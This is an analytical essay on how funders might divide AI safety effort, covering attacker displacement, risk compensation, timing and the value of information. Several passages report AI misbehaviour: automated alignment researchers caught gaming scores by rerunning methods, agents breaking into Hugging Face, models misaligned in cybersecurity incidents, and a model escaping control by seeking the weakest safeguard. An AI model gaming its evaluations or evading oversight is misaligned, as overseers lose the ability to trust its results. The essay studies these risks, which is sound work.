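MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the low figure with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. One factor might be how a civilisation treats animals, and another how it uses its resources. If there are ten factors and each is 80%, the future is worth only about 11% of the best possible one, even though no single factor looks bad.

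*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, makes two criticisms of this model. It calls leaving out futures that are worse than nothing a major mistake, since humanity could easily produce one. Suppose that a surviving civilisation has a 90% chance of a future worth 10% of the best and a 10% chance of one worth minus 50%. The average is 4%, so each point of survival adds less than half as much value as before. The example also suggests a different aim for work on flourishing, because replacing the terrible futures with ordinary ones would raise the average from 4% to 10% without making the best futures any more likely.

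The reply's other criticism is that MacAskill understates what his own reasoning implies. If the value of the future is a product of hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth as little as 10⁻²⁰ of a nearly ideal one. Work on flourishing would then probably matter more than work on survival, even if flourishing were extremely hard to improve.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the gap alone. In a product, raising any one factor from 80% to 100%, including survival, multiplies the total by 1.25, however many factors there are. The enormous gains require improving many factors together, which is likely to be harder the more factors there are.

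So the choice between survival and flourishing depends on tractability, as it did for A, B and C. Forethought's *Better Futures* concedes that flourishing is probably less tractable but considers it more neglected. With survival at 80% and the value of the future at 10%, one point of survival adds 0.1 points of expected value, while one point of value adds 0.8. Effort that would add a point to survival is therefore better spent on flourishing only if it would add more than an eighth of a point there. The improvement also has to last. MacAskill argues that actions this century can predictably affect the far future, but a reform that later generations reversed would add very little.

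## How do attackers and developers respond to added protection?

Added protection can reduce harm by less than tests suggest when attackers or developers change their behavior in response, and it occasionally increases the harm. A criminal whose usual trick stops working will look for another, and a company that finds a way to make its AI system safer may release it sooner or build a more powerful one. Accidents, such as an AI agent overpaying refunds, fall by roughly as much as tests of a new safeguard suggest, because fixing one software fault doesn't make others more common.

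### When the attacker has another route

Suppose an attacker can make only one attempt and has two routes to the same harm. Tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions works 10% of the time, and stealing the model's files works 6% of the time. The attacker takes the better route, so the risk is 10%. If the developer halves the chatbot trick's success rate to 5%, the attacker switches to theft, so the risk falls to 6% rather than 5%. Security researchers use the term "displacement" for this switch to a less protected route.

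At first, work on the second route doesn't reduce the risk, because even blocking theft completely would leave it at 10%. That work starts to help only once the first route's success rate has fallen below 6%.

When the next-best route lies between the old and new success rates of the protected one,

share of the gain lost = (next-best rate − new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)

In the example, the loss is (6 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5), or 20% of the gain. If theft worked 9% of the time, the loss would be 80%, and if it worked 4% of the time, there would be no loss. A test of the first route alone would show its success rate falling from 10% to 5% in all three cases, so it can't show how much of the gain is lost.

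The attacker switches routes because there is only time for one attempt. An attacker who could try both would succeed 15.4% of the time before the improvement and 10.7% afterwards, a fall of 4.7 percentage points. Displacement matters most when limited time, limited money or the risk of getting caught forces attackers to choose between routes.

Displacement can also increase the damage if attackers care about different things from their victims. Suppose a criminal can either try to steal $100,000 with a fake invoice or try to extract an $80,000 ransom from a hospital that would suffer $1 million of harm, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The criminal prefers the invoice, and the expected loss is $10,000. If a new filter halves the chance that the invoice works, the criminal turns to the hospital, and the expected loss rises to $100,000.

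### Defending several routes

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studies how a defender should divide resources against an adversary such as a terrorist group. In the simplest case, money spent on one site has no effect on any other. If the attacker sees the defences before choosing a target (a Stackelberg game), the defender should make the attacker's best target less attractive until it is no better than the next, then make both less attractive together.

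Suppose three routes have success rates of 10%, 6% and 3%, and each unit of effort lowers one route's rate by one percentage point.

| Total units spent | Success rates of the three routes | Risk | Points removed per unit since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 6%, 3% | 10% | – |
| 4 | 6%, 6%, 3% | 6% | 1 |
| 10 | 3%, 3%, 3% | 3% | 0.5 |
| 13 | 2%, 2%, 2% | 2% | 0.33 |

Ten units of effort bring the risk down to 3%. Spending all ten on the first route would leave the risk at 6%, and splitting them equally among the routes would leave it at 6.7%. Returns diminish even though the work never gets harder, because each further percentage point of reduction requires work on more routes.

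The equal-marginal-benefit rule can mislead here. Once the first two routes are tied at 6%, a unit of effort spent on only one of them removes no risk, because the attacker will use the other. A funder who evaluated one unit at a time would conclude that further work was pointless. The right comparison is between a package that lowers the risk from both routes and other uses of the same effort.

Powell also considers border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. An attacker can't avoid this kind of protection by switching routes, so it becomes more valuable as more routes are tied for the lead. A measure that takes a point off every route is worth up to one unit of effort when one route leads, and up to three when three are tied. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is an example of such protection, because it can stop a would-be attacker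 whichever AI model supplied the instructions.

Schneier (2008), a blog post by a security specialist, reports a stronger argument that protection makes sense only if it can cover a whole class of targets and losing one of them would have large consequences. This argument is reasonable for shopping centres, where an attacker loses little by switching to another. It is too strong for routes that differ in difficulty, as the 4 points gained in the first example show.

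Some measures work against both attackers and accidents. One of Powell's settings combines strategic and non-strategic threats, with public health as an example. Better hospital capacity would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics, and a natural epidemic won't shift to another target in response, as an attacker might. A funder should therefore discount only the benefit that comes from stopping attackers.

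### Keeping the defences secret

If the attacker can't see how the defender has divided the budget, the best division is often partly random. The classic example is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Unless one side is much stronger, any fixed division can lose to an opponent who guesses it.

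Suppose the developer has one team that can completely block either of the two routes, with success rates of 10% and 6%, but not both. If the attacker can see which route is blocked, the team should block the first, which leaves a risk of 6%. Secrecy reduces this risk. If the team chooses in secret, blocking the first route with a probability of 62.5% and the second with a probability of 37.5%, each route works only 3.75% of the time, even if the attacker knows these probabilities.

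A developer could use this idea to decide which accounts or conversations its staff will review. It works less well for a chatbot's filters, because an attacker can send test requests and see which ones get through.

Visible spending can also reveal a weakness. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, considers a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak. Extra protection for a weak site makes an attack there less likely to succeed, but it may also draw the attacker's attention to it.

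### An attacker who decides how hard to try

Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending treats the probability of an attack as fixed. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who sees the company's defences and then decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attacker makes y independent attempts, then

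chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − s)^y

An attempt costs the attacker c, and a breach is worth G. The attacker gives up entirely once

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

which is close to c ÷ G when attempts are cheap. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching this point the price of deterrence.

In one of their examples, a breach costs the company $100,000 and is worth the same to the attacker, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The attacker gives up when the success rate per attempt falls below about 9.5%. The table applies their formulas to this example, using Gordon and Loeb's class II curve.

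| Success rate per attempt at the start | Attempts if the company spends nothing | Chance of a breach | Best spending in Gordon and Loeb's model | Best spending if the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 55% | $7,300 | $4,600 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 86% | $17,900 | $23,900 |
| 79% | 1.8 | 94% | $26,400 | $89,800 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 95% | $19,900 | $0 |

At 79%, the company should spend 90% of the potential loss, far above the 37% bound. Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending can approach the whole potential loss, even with the log-convex returns for which the original bound holds. At 85%, deterrence would cost more than the breach, so the company should spend nothing. When deterrence is cheap, as at 20%, the best spending is lower than in the original model.

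In this example, partial protection can cost a company more than doing nothing. A company that starts at 79% and spends the $26,400 recommended under Gordon and Loeb's formula still faces an 82% chance of a breach. Its total expected cost is about $108,000, compared with $94,000 if it had done nothing and $90,000 if it had paid for full deterrence.

An attacker at first responds to better defences by making more attempts. If the success rate per attempt falls from 79% to 24%, the number of attempts roughly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.7, and the chance of a breach falls from 94% to 63%. Without the extra attempts it would have fallen to 38%, so they cancel about 45% of the gain. Below a success rate of 24%, further protection makes the attacker try less.

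An attempted attack on a chatbot may cost almost nothing. If each attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $10,000, a rational attacker would give up only if the developer held the success rate to about 1 in 10,000. If account bans and identity checks raised the cost of an attempt to $100, 1 in 100 would be enough. Making attempts expensive may therefore be easier than making the filter nearly perfect. This calculation is less useful for a universal jailbreak, because once an attacker has found one, later attempts are no longer independent.

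Ebel and Mitra consider a single company. An attacker who gives up on that company may move to another, so the spending that is best for the company can help its finances much more than it helps society.

### When safety makes developers bolder

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection has made risk-taking safer. An AI developer might respond to a better safeguard by releasing a model earlier, giving it more customers or allowing it to act with less supervision. Suppose that the safeguard cuts the danger of each use by a share d and the developer then increases use by a share g. Then

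new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − d) × (1 + g)

Suppose a safeguard cuts the danger per use by a fraction d, and the developer responds by increasing use by a fraction g. The response offsets part of the safeguard's benefit if g is less than d ÷ (1 − d), all of it if the two are equal, and more than all of it if g is larger. For example, a safeguard that cuts the danger per use by 20% loses its whole benefit if use rises by 25%, while one that halves the danger loses its whole benefit only if use doubles.

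A developer with a fixed limit on tolerable risk can completely offset a safeguard's benefit without breaking its own rules. If the developer accepts a 3% risk and a new safeguard lowers its current model's risk to 1.5%, the developer can release a model that is twice as dangerous and be back at 3%. The safeguard has then made a more capable model available, which may be valuable, but it hasn't reduced the risk.

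Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide computing power between safety and performance. In their formula,

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

where A is how productive safety work is, α is how well safety scales with compute, and θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a breakthrough doubles A and spending on safety stays the same, developers cancel the gain once performance^θ has doubled. When θ is 1, performance has to double as well, but when θ is 2, a 41% increase is enough. When θ is zero or negative, better performance doesn't make disaster any more likely. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible case, since customers are unlikely to buy one that isn't safe.

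Under the same formula, funders who give developers computing power can make disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous if θ is greater than α ÷ β, where β is how well performance scales with compute. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of spending lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16%. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because it can win the race and still afford safety. A smaller subsidy can do harm, even when the developer is somewhat more cautious than its rivals.

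In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that giving every company more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many companies are racing, though it always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. With few companies, more resources may improve safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. With many, companies race even if they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

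### When better safety raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, provides the clearest case of more than complete offsetting. It models two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Either state could cause a disaster that harms both.

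In one of their examples, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state tries to use it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, two states level in the race use only the weaker one. If safety research then lowers the powerful version's risk from 21% to 19%, both states switch to it, and the risk of each attempt rises from 5% to 19%. Once the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, the states use the most powerful version available at every stage of the race, and any further safety improvement reduces the total risk.

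Safety work on the powerful version can therefore be useless, harmful or helpful, depending on the risk level before and after. Lowering its risk from 30% to 21% achieves nothing, because nobody was going to use it. Lowering it from 21% to 19% does harm, while lowering it from 16% to 10% helps. Lowering it from 21% to below 5% would also help, so a large reduction can be worthwhile even when the first part of it alone would not be.

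Stafford and colleagues find that hostility between the states makes this problem less likely. Bitter rivals already use the most dangerous version, so making it safer would do little to increase its use, although their race is more dangerous overall. They suggest in the draft that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made enough progress, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. The first suggestion would be hard to follow, since researchers seldom know how close governments are to deploying a weapon. The calculations assume that the states settle on the least dangerous of the possible outcomes.

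In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs and finds that they offset only part of the added protection. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Its 75% baseline risk of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate. The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive.

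| Productivity of safety research | Share of compute that labs put into capability research | Risk if that share had stayed at 50% | Risk after the labs respond | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% | – |
| 25% higher | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 33% |
| Twice as high | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

Each lab weighs the danger that another month of delay would remove against the advantage of arriving earlier. When safety research is more productive, less danger remains for delay to remove, so the labs speed up. The loss in the last row might be larger if the model let labs put more than 95% of their compute into capability research. Labs also race harder, and reach that limit, when safety research is 25% less productive than in the baseline, because they then learn too little from delay.

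Faster safety progress would not necessarily end a race either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies whose danger depends on how far their technology has moved ahead of a safety threshold. Racing at full speed remains a possible outcome even when the threshold advances almost as fast as the technology can. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early to gain the advantage of moving first, but can also lead them to hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

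### How large risk compensation is in practice

These results all come from models, and some evidence from outside AI suggests that people can respond less than a theory of risk compensation would allow. In the best-known dispute, which is about cars, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, and that this had cancelled the expected saving in lives. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

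Added protection can keep most of its benefit even if people respond by taking noticeably more risks. If a safety device halved the danger of each risky manoeuvre and drivers responded by making 25% more of them, the total danger would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%, so the response would undo a quarter of the benefit.

AI developers could respond to added protection more strongly than drivers do. A careless driver may die in the crash, while a developer bears only part of the damage from a disaster and could gain a lot by being first. A driver may also hardly notice a stronger door frame, but developers measure risk deliberately. Their safety frameworks make release depend on adequate safeguards, so a company waiting for a safeguard knows it can launch once that safeguard is ready.

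On the other hand, competitors may pay more attention to one another than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position. Judging by its title, they respond mainly to falling behind. If real developers behave the same way, a safety improvement that doesn't change their positions may provoke little response.

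### How much to discount

A funder shouldn't apply the same discount to all safety work. A fix that prevents an accident needs no discount if people keep using the product the same way, and neither does a measure that covers every route an attacker might take. A filter may need a discount of nearly 100% against skilled criminals if several other companies' models would help them equally well, but almost none against novices who would give up rather than look for another model.

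Red teams usually attack the safeguard that the developer has just improved. The funder can estimate displacement by instead letting them use any route to the same harm within a fixed budget. The change in their overall success would then include the effect of switching routes.

The estimated benefit of work on loss of control may need two discounts. A model that tries to escape its developer's control could look for the weakest safeguard, as a human attacker does, and the developer may move faster because the work succeeded. A quarter to a third, based on Gan's scenario, is a reasonable starting figure for the second discount, but nobody has measured it. It could exceed 100% for work that makes a dangerous system just safe enough to release. The two discounts compound, so losing a fifth of the benefit to displacement and a quarter of the rest to faster development leaves 60%.

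Even if attackers' responses cancel only a small part of the gain from safety work, they can change where the next unit should go. In the three-risk example, the first unit removed 0.52 percentage points at A and 0.48 at B. If A is a misuse risk and attackers' switching cancels a fifth of the gain, the unit removes only 0.42 points there, and B should come first. Cancelling 8% of the gain at A would make the two about equal. If developers' responses cancelled the same share of the gain from every kind of safety work, the total benefit would be smaller but the order would stay the same.

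## When should effort be spent now, held back or used to learn more?

A funder can spend its whole budget now, save some for later, when the work may be cheaper, or pay to find out how large a risk is before deciding what to do about it. Waiting does little harm if the danger is far off, but if the danger arrives next year, the saved money may come too late.

### Early and late scenarios

Cotton-Barratt built his 2015 model to compare work for two scenarios. In the early one, AI with roughly human-level general abilities arrives within 20 years, which then meant by 2035. In the late one, it arrives in the 50 years after that. Early arrival favours direct research on the problem, while late arrival leaves time for recruiting and training people, which could take decades to pay off. For each scenario,

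value of one more unit of work = probability of the scenario × relevance of present work ÷ total effort the scenario will receive

Relevance measures how useful today's work will be when the AI arrives. It is probably higher if AI arrives early, because people have a better idea of what early systems will need. The division by total effort follows from logarithmic returns. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so one more researcher today makes less difference.

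Only the ratios between the two scenarios affect the comparison, and Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late ÷ early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late ÷ early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

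Multiplying the first three medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives 3.3. Work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely by the median estimate.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total effort on a problem by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher until the AI arrives. A unit of work then has the most effect where little work has been done. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

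The estimates are weak evidence. They came from a handful of colleagues, who discussed the probabilities before answering but not the other ratios. In the first model, early work is anywhere from about an eighth as valuable as late work, using the lowest answer to every question, to about 150 times as valuable, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work probably had broadly similar value, and that early scenarios might be getting too little attention. He suspected that few people would want to spend 20 years on something that would probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

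### What has changed since 2015

More than half of the early period has passed, and some well-placed people expect rapid progress in the rest of it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to *AI #193* (thezvi). Companies have to warn investors in a prospectus about what might happen, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast.

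If the early scenario is now as likely as the late one, and the other medians still hold, early work is 15 times as valuable as late work in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. Early work is more valuable in both models once the early scenario is more than a third as likely as the late one.

But the other ratios have probably changed too. About 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and the number had grown sixfold by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. If most of the newcomers are preparing for AI that arrives soon, the early scenario may have received more work than the late one. If it has received five times as much, for example, early work is better under the second model only if early arrival is more than five times as likely as late arrival.

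### When AI can do the research

A newer reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do much of the research for far less money. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

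The automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each proposed a method, wrote it up, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden to check that the improvement was real.

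The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no clear difference.

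An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours each would cost about $960, less than one human researcher's pay for a day. These figures leave out the cost of the training chips.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The automated score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This narrower title fits the evidence better, because every behaviour in the study already had a benchmark.

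The methods may have harmed the models in ways that the tests were too small to confirm. The small models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five, but the capability check would reliably reject a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a lucky score.

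It is less clear whether such results carry over to commercial models. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23%, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. But the best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models.

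The August study was more successful. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% may be somewhat inflated, because Sonnet 5 used the same kind of test to choose its data.

### What should not wait

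Suppose a piece of safety work costs $1 million today and would cost $100,000 in two years. A funder who waits can buy ten times as much, but loses whatever the work would have prevented in the meantime. Waiting buys more protection per dollar if

share of the benefit still left × (cost now ÷ cost later) > 1

If a third of the benefit would have come in the first two years, waiting two years still yields 6.7 times as much benefit per dollar. Waiting stops being worthwhile only if more than 90% of the benefit would have come in those two years. The advantage of waiting is smaller if the price might not fall, or if the funder has nothing equally useful to buy with the money saved.

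Some work would lose almost all its benefit if it were left until automated researchers could do it cheaply. A developer needs to secure its models and monitor its automated researchers before giving them important work. Laws and international agreements also take time to negotiate, however cheap research becomes. Christiano argues for acting immediately, and probably for slowing AI development now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough to make it possible to stop later if necessary.

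Work on what automated researchers should aim for also becomes more valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual research, which covers what developers should aim for and how to measure it. He expects AI to take over the experiments first, because they need much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Companies will develop those skills anyway, so he sees little reason for safety funders to speed up their development. Conceptual research is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. Better measures would also make the experiments AI runs more useful.

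The August study supports this argument. When Chen and colleagues let the automated researchers optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. For a danger with no benchmark, the automated researchers would have no score to improve. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly proposes giving AI the tasks that produce an easily checked number, which would free people to work out how harm might happen and what to measure.

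Funders can also prepare for automation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends writing research agendas and experimental protocols in advance, and setting limits on AI systems' authority. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that AI can already run many processes that people have designed, such as routine monitoring, even if it is not ready to choose its own research directions.

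There are two good objections to dividing the work this neatly. Researchers often discover what to measure by running experiments, so a field that postponed all its experiments would probably do worse conceptual research. Forecasts of what AI will automate first may also be wrong. A funder can allow for both by continuing to fund some experiments, especially those that help design better measures, and postponing large searches for the best training method.

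A deeper problem with leaving most safety research to AI is that the research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive anyone. AI systems could produce more studies than people can check, and errors in those studies could be related in ways that are hard to spot. If many studies share a mistaken assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one study would.

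Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers fully automating alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that will do all the remaining research is itself alignment work, the last that people would do, and they would have to get it right without that AI's help. This argument allows for AI assistance, but it means cheap automated research can't replace the work of deciding when to trust automated researchers.

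### How much is it worth to know?

So far, the three-risk example has treated A's remaining risk of 2% as certain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that A's safeguards do not work, in which case its remaining risk is 20%. A's expected risk is then 5.6%, and further effort reduces it at the same rate as before. The table compares dividing the ten units of effort using only these odds with first finding out whether the safeguards work. C receives nothing in either case.

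| What the funder knows | Units to A and B | Total risk left if A is at 2% | Total risk left if A is at 20% | Expected risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the odds | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.58% | 8.00% | 5.26% |
| The truth | 3.0 and 7.0, or 8.7 and 1.3 | 4.30% | 6.86% | 4.81% |

Learning the truth before dividing the budget lowers the expected risk by 0.45 percentage points. This reduction is called the value of information. It is worth about 1.5 of the ten units, because a funder who spent 1.5 units on a perfect test and divided the other 8.5 correctly would have the same expected risk as one who skipped the test.

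Now suppose the only uncertainty is whether A is at 2% or 4%, with each equally likely. Without knowing which is right, the best division gives A 4.0 units of effort. Finding out lowers the expected risk by just 0.04 points, which is worth about 0.15 of a unit.

The second doubt is more evenly balanced, but either answer would change the division only slightly. A funder who didn't know the truth would give A about one unit too many or 0.7 too few, compared with 2.6 too many or 3.2 too few in the first case. The harm from a wrong division grows roughly with the square of the mistake, so the first doubt is about ten times as important to settle. Learning whether C stood at 0.8% or 1.2% wouldn't help, because C would receive no effort either way.

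When a risk is already partly mitigated, a funder should usually test whether the safeguards work at all before paying for a more precise estimate of how well they work.

Real tests can miss broken safeguards. If a test detects them only half the time and never raises a false alarm, passing it lowers the chance that A's safeguards are broken from 20% to 11%. The test is worth 0.15 points, a third as much as a perfect one. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

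The funder can support some work while a test runs. In the first case, A should get at least 3.0 units and B at least 1.3 whatever the result, so the funder can spend those units immediately and hold back the rest, just under six, until the result arrives.

### Research on global catastrophes

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the same idea to global catastrophic risks, which could seriously harm or destroy civilisation. The usual calculation needs a price for the catastrophe, and published figures run from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett avoids this by asking how much a funder could pay for research before the cost of each unit of risk reduction became as high as it was without the research:

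value of research = expected value of (cost before × reduction after ÷ reduction before − cost after)

"Before" refers to the best option without the research, and "after" to the best option with it. Suppose a funder would have spent $100 million to remove one percentage point of risk, and research reveals another option that costs the same but removes 1.5 points. The research is worth up to $50 million, because at that price the funder pays $150 million in total for 1.5 points, which is still $100 million per point.

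Barrett's example has two protective measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion and helps only against easily visible ones. Storing a year's food for everyone costs $1.8 trillion and also helps after a comet impact or a nuclear war. Perfect information about the risks and how well each measure works is worth $400 million if the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, and $2 billion if it includes nuclear war.

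Including nuclear war also changes which measure is likely to be more cost-effective. Deflecting asteroids is almost certainly better than storing food if the analysis leaves out nuclear war, but there is an 80% chance that storing food is better once nuclear war is included. An analyst who studied only asteroids could therefore recommend the wrong measure, even with a precise estimate.

These sums come from deliberately simple assumptions, and they are upper limits because no real research removes all uncertainty. Barrett also leaves out budget limits. The formula can give research a positive value even when the best option stays the same, although under the usual definition, information that cannot change a decision is worth nothing. Barrett's practical advice doesn't depend on this difference. He suggests starting with rough ranges for as many risks and measures as possible, then using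 the value of information to decide which to study more closely.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The calculation for A used a 20% chance that the safeguards do not work, but a funder may have no good basis for that number. One alternative is minimax regret. For each possible state of the world, the regret of a division of effort is how much more risk it leaves than the best division for that state. The funder chooses the division whose largest regret across those states is smallest.

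| Approach | Units to A and B | Total risk left if A is at 2% | Total risk left if A is at 20% | Largest regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the 2% estimate | 3.0 and 7.0 | 4.30% | 11.71% | 4.85 |
| Assume a 20% chance of failure | 5.5 and 4.5 | 4.58% | 8.00% | 1.14 |
| Minimax regret | 6.5 and 3.5 | 4.81% | 7.37% | 0.51 |
| Prepare for the worst case | 8.7 and 1.3 | 5.54% | 6.86% | 1.25 |

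Minimizing maximum regret loses about half a point compared with the best allocation if the safeguards work, but limits the loss to the same amount if they fail. Preparing only for the worst case has a larger maximum regret than assuming a 20% chance of failure, because it takes so much effort away from B.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each state is, which is a weakness when the funder knows something about the odds. Here it divides effort as if there were a 35% chance that A's safeguards do not work, so a funder confident that the chance was 1% would waste effort by following it. The answer also depends on which possibilities the funder lists, so adding an even worse but far-fetched one could move more effort to A. The rule is most useful when every possibility on the list is credible but people cannot agree on the odds.

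### Reserves for unforeseen risks

No rule can divide a budget among risks that nobody has thought of, but a funder can hold some effort in reserve for them. In the original example, with A at 2%, holding back one of the ten units leaves about 0.26 points more risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new risk appears during the year. If none appears, the funder spends the unit on A and B, but the delay reduces its value by a fifth. Holding the unit back is then worthwhile if it would reduce the new risk by more than about 0.7 points.

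The first unit of effort on A removes only 0.52 points, so the new risk would have to be larger or easier to reduce than A is now, which is plausible if it has no safeguards yet. For example, if the first unit cut a new risk of 10% by a tenth, it would remove 1 point. Each further unit held in reserve is harder to justify, because withholding it gives up a larger reduction in A and B and it would achieve less against the new risk.

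A reserve also has to be usable before the harm occurs. Money helps only if the funder can hire people or buy computing power by then, and a grant that expires at the end of the year cannot serve as a reserve. Funding researchers who can change subject quickly may be more useful than holding the same sum in cash. However, if automated research becomes cheap and trustworthy, cash will become a much better reserve.

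## Where does AI safety effort go now, and is it well divided?

AI companies probably control more of the money, staff and computing power for safety than anyone else, but they publish little about which risks these resources go to. Philanthropists and governments publish some figures, but these cover different periods and kinds of work, so adding them up wouldn't give a reliable total. None of the figures measures what the last unit of effort achieved, so they can suggest that the division is lopsided but can't prove it.

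### Philanthropic and government money

Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That sum covers all their causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving so far, so they probably gave much less to AI safety that year.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Grants often last several years, so this one can't be compared directly with an annual budget.

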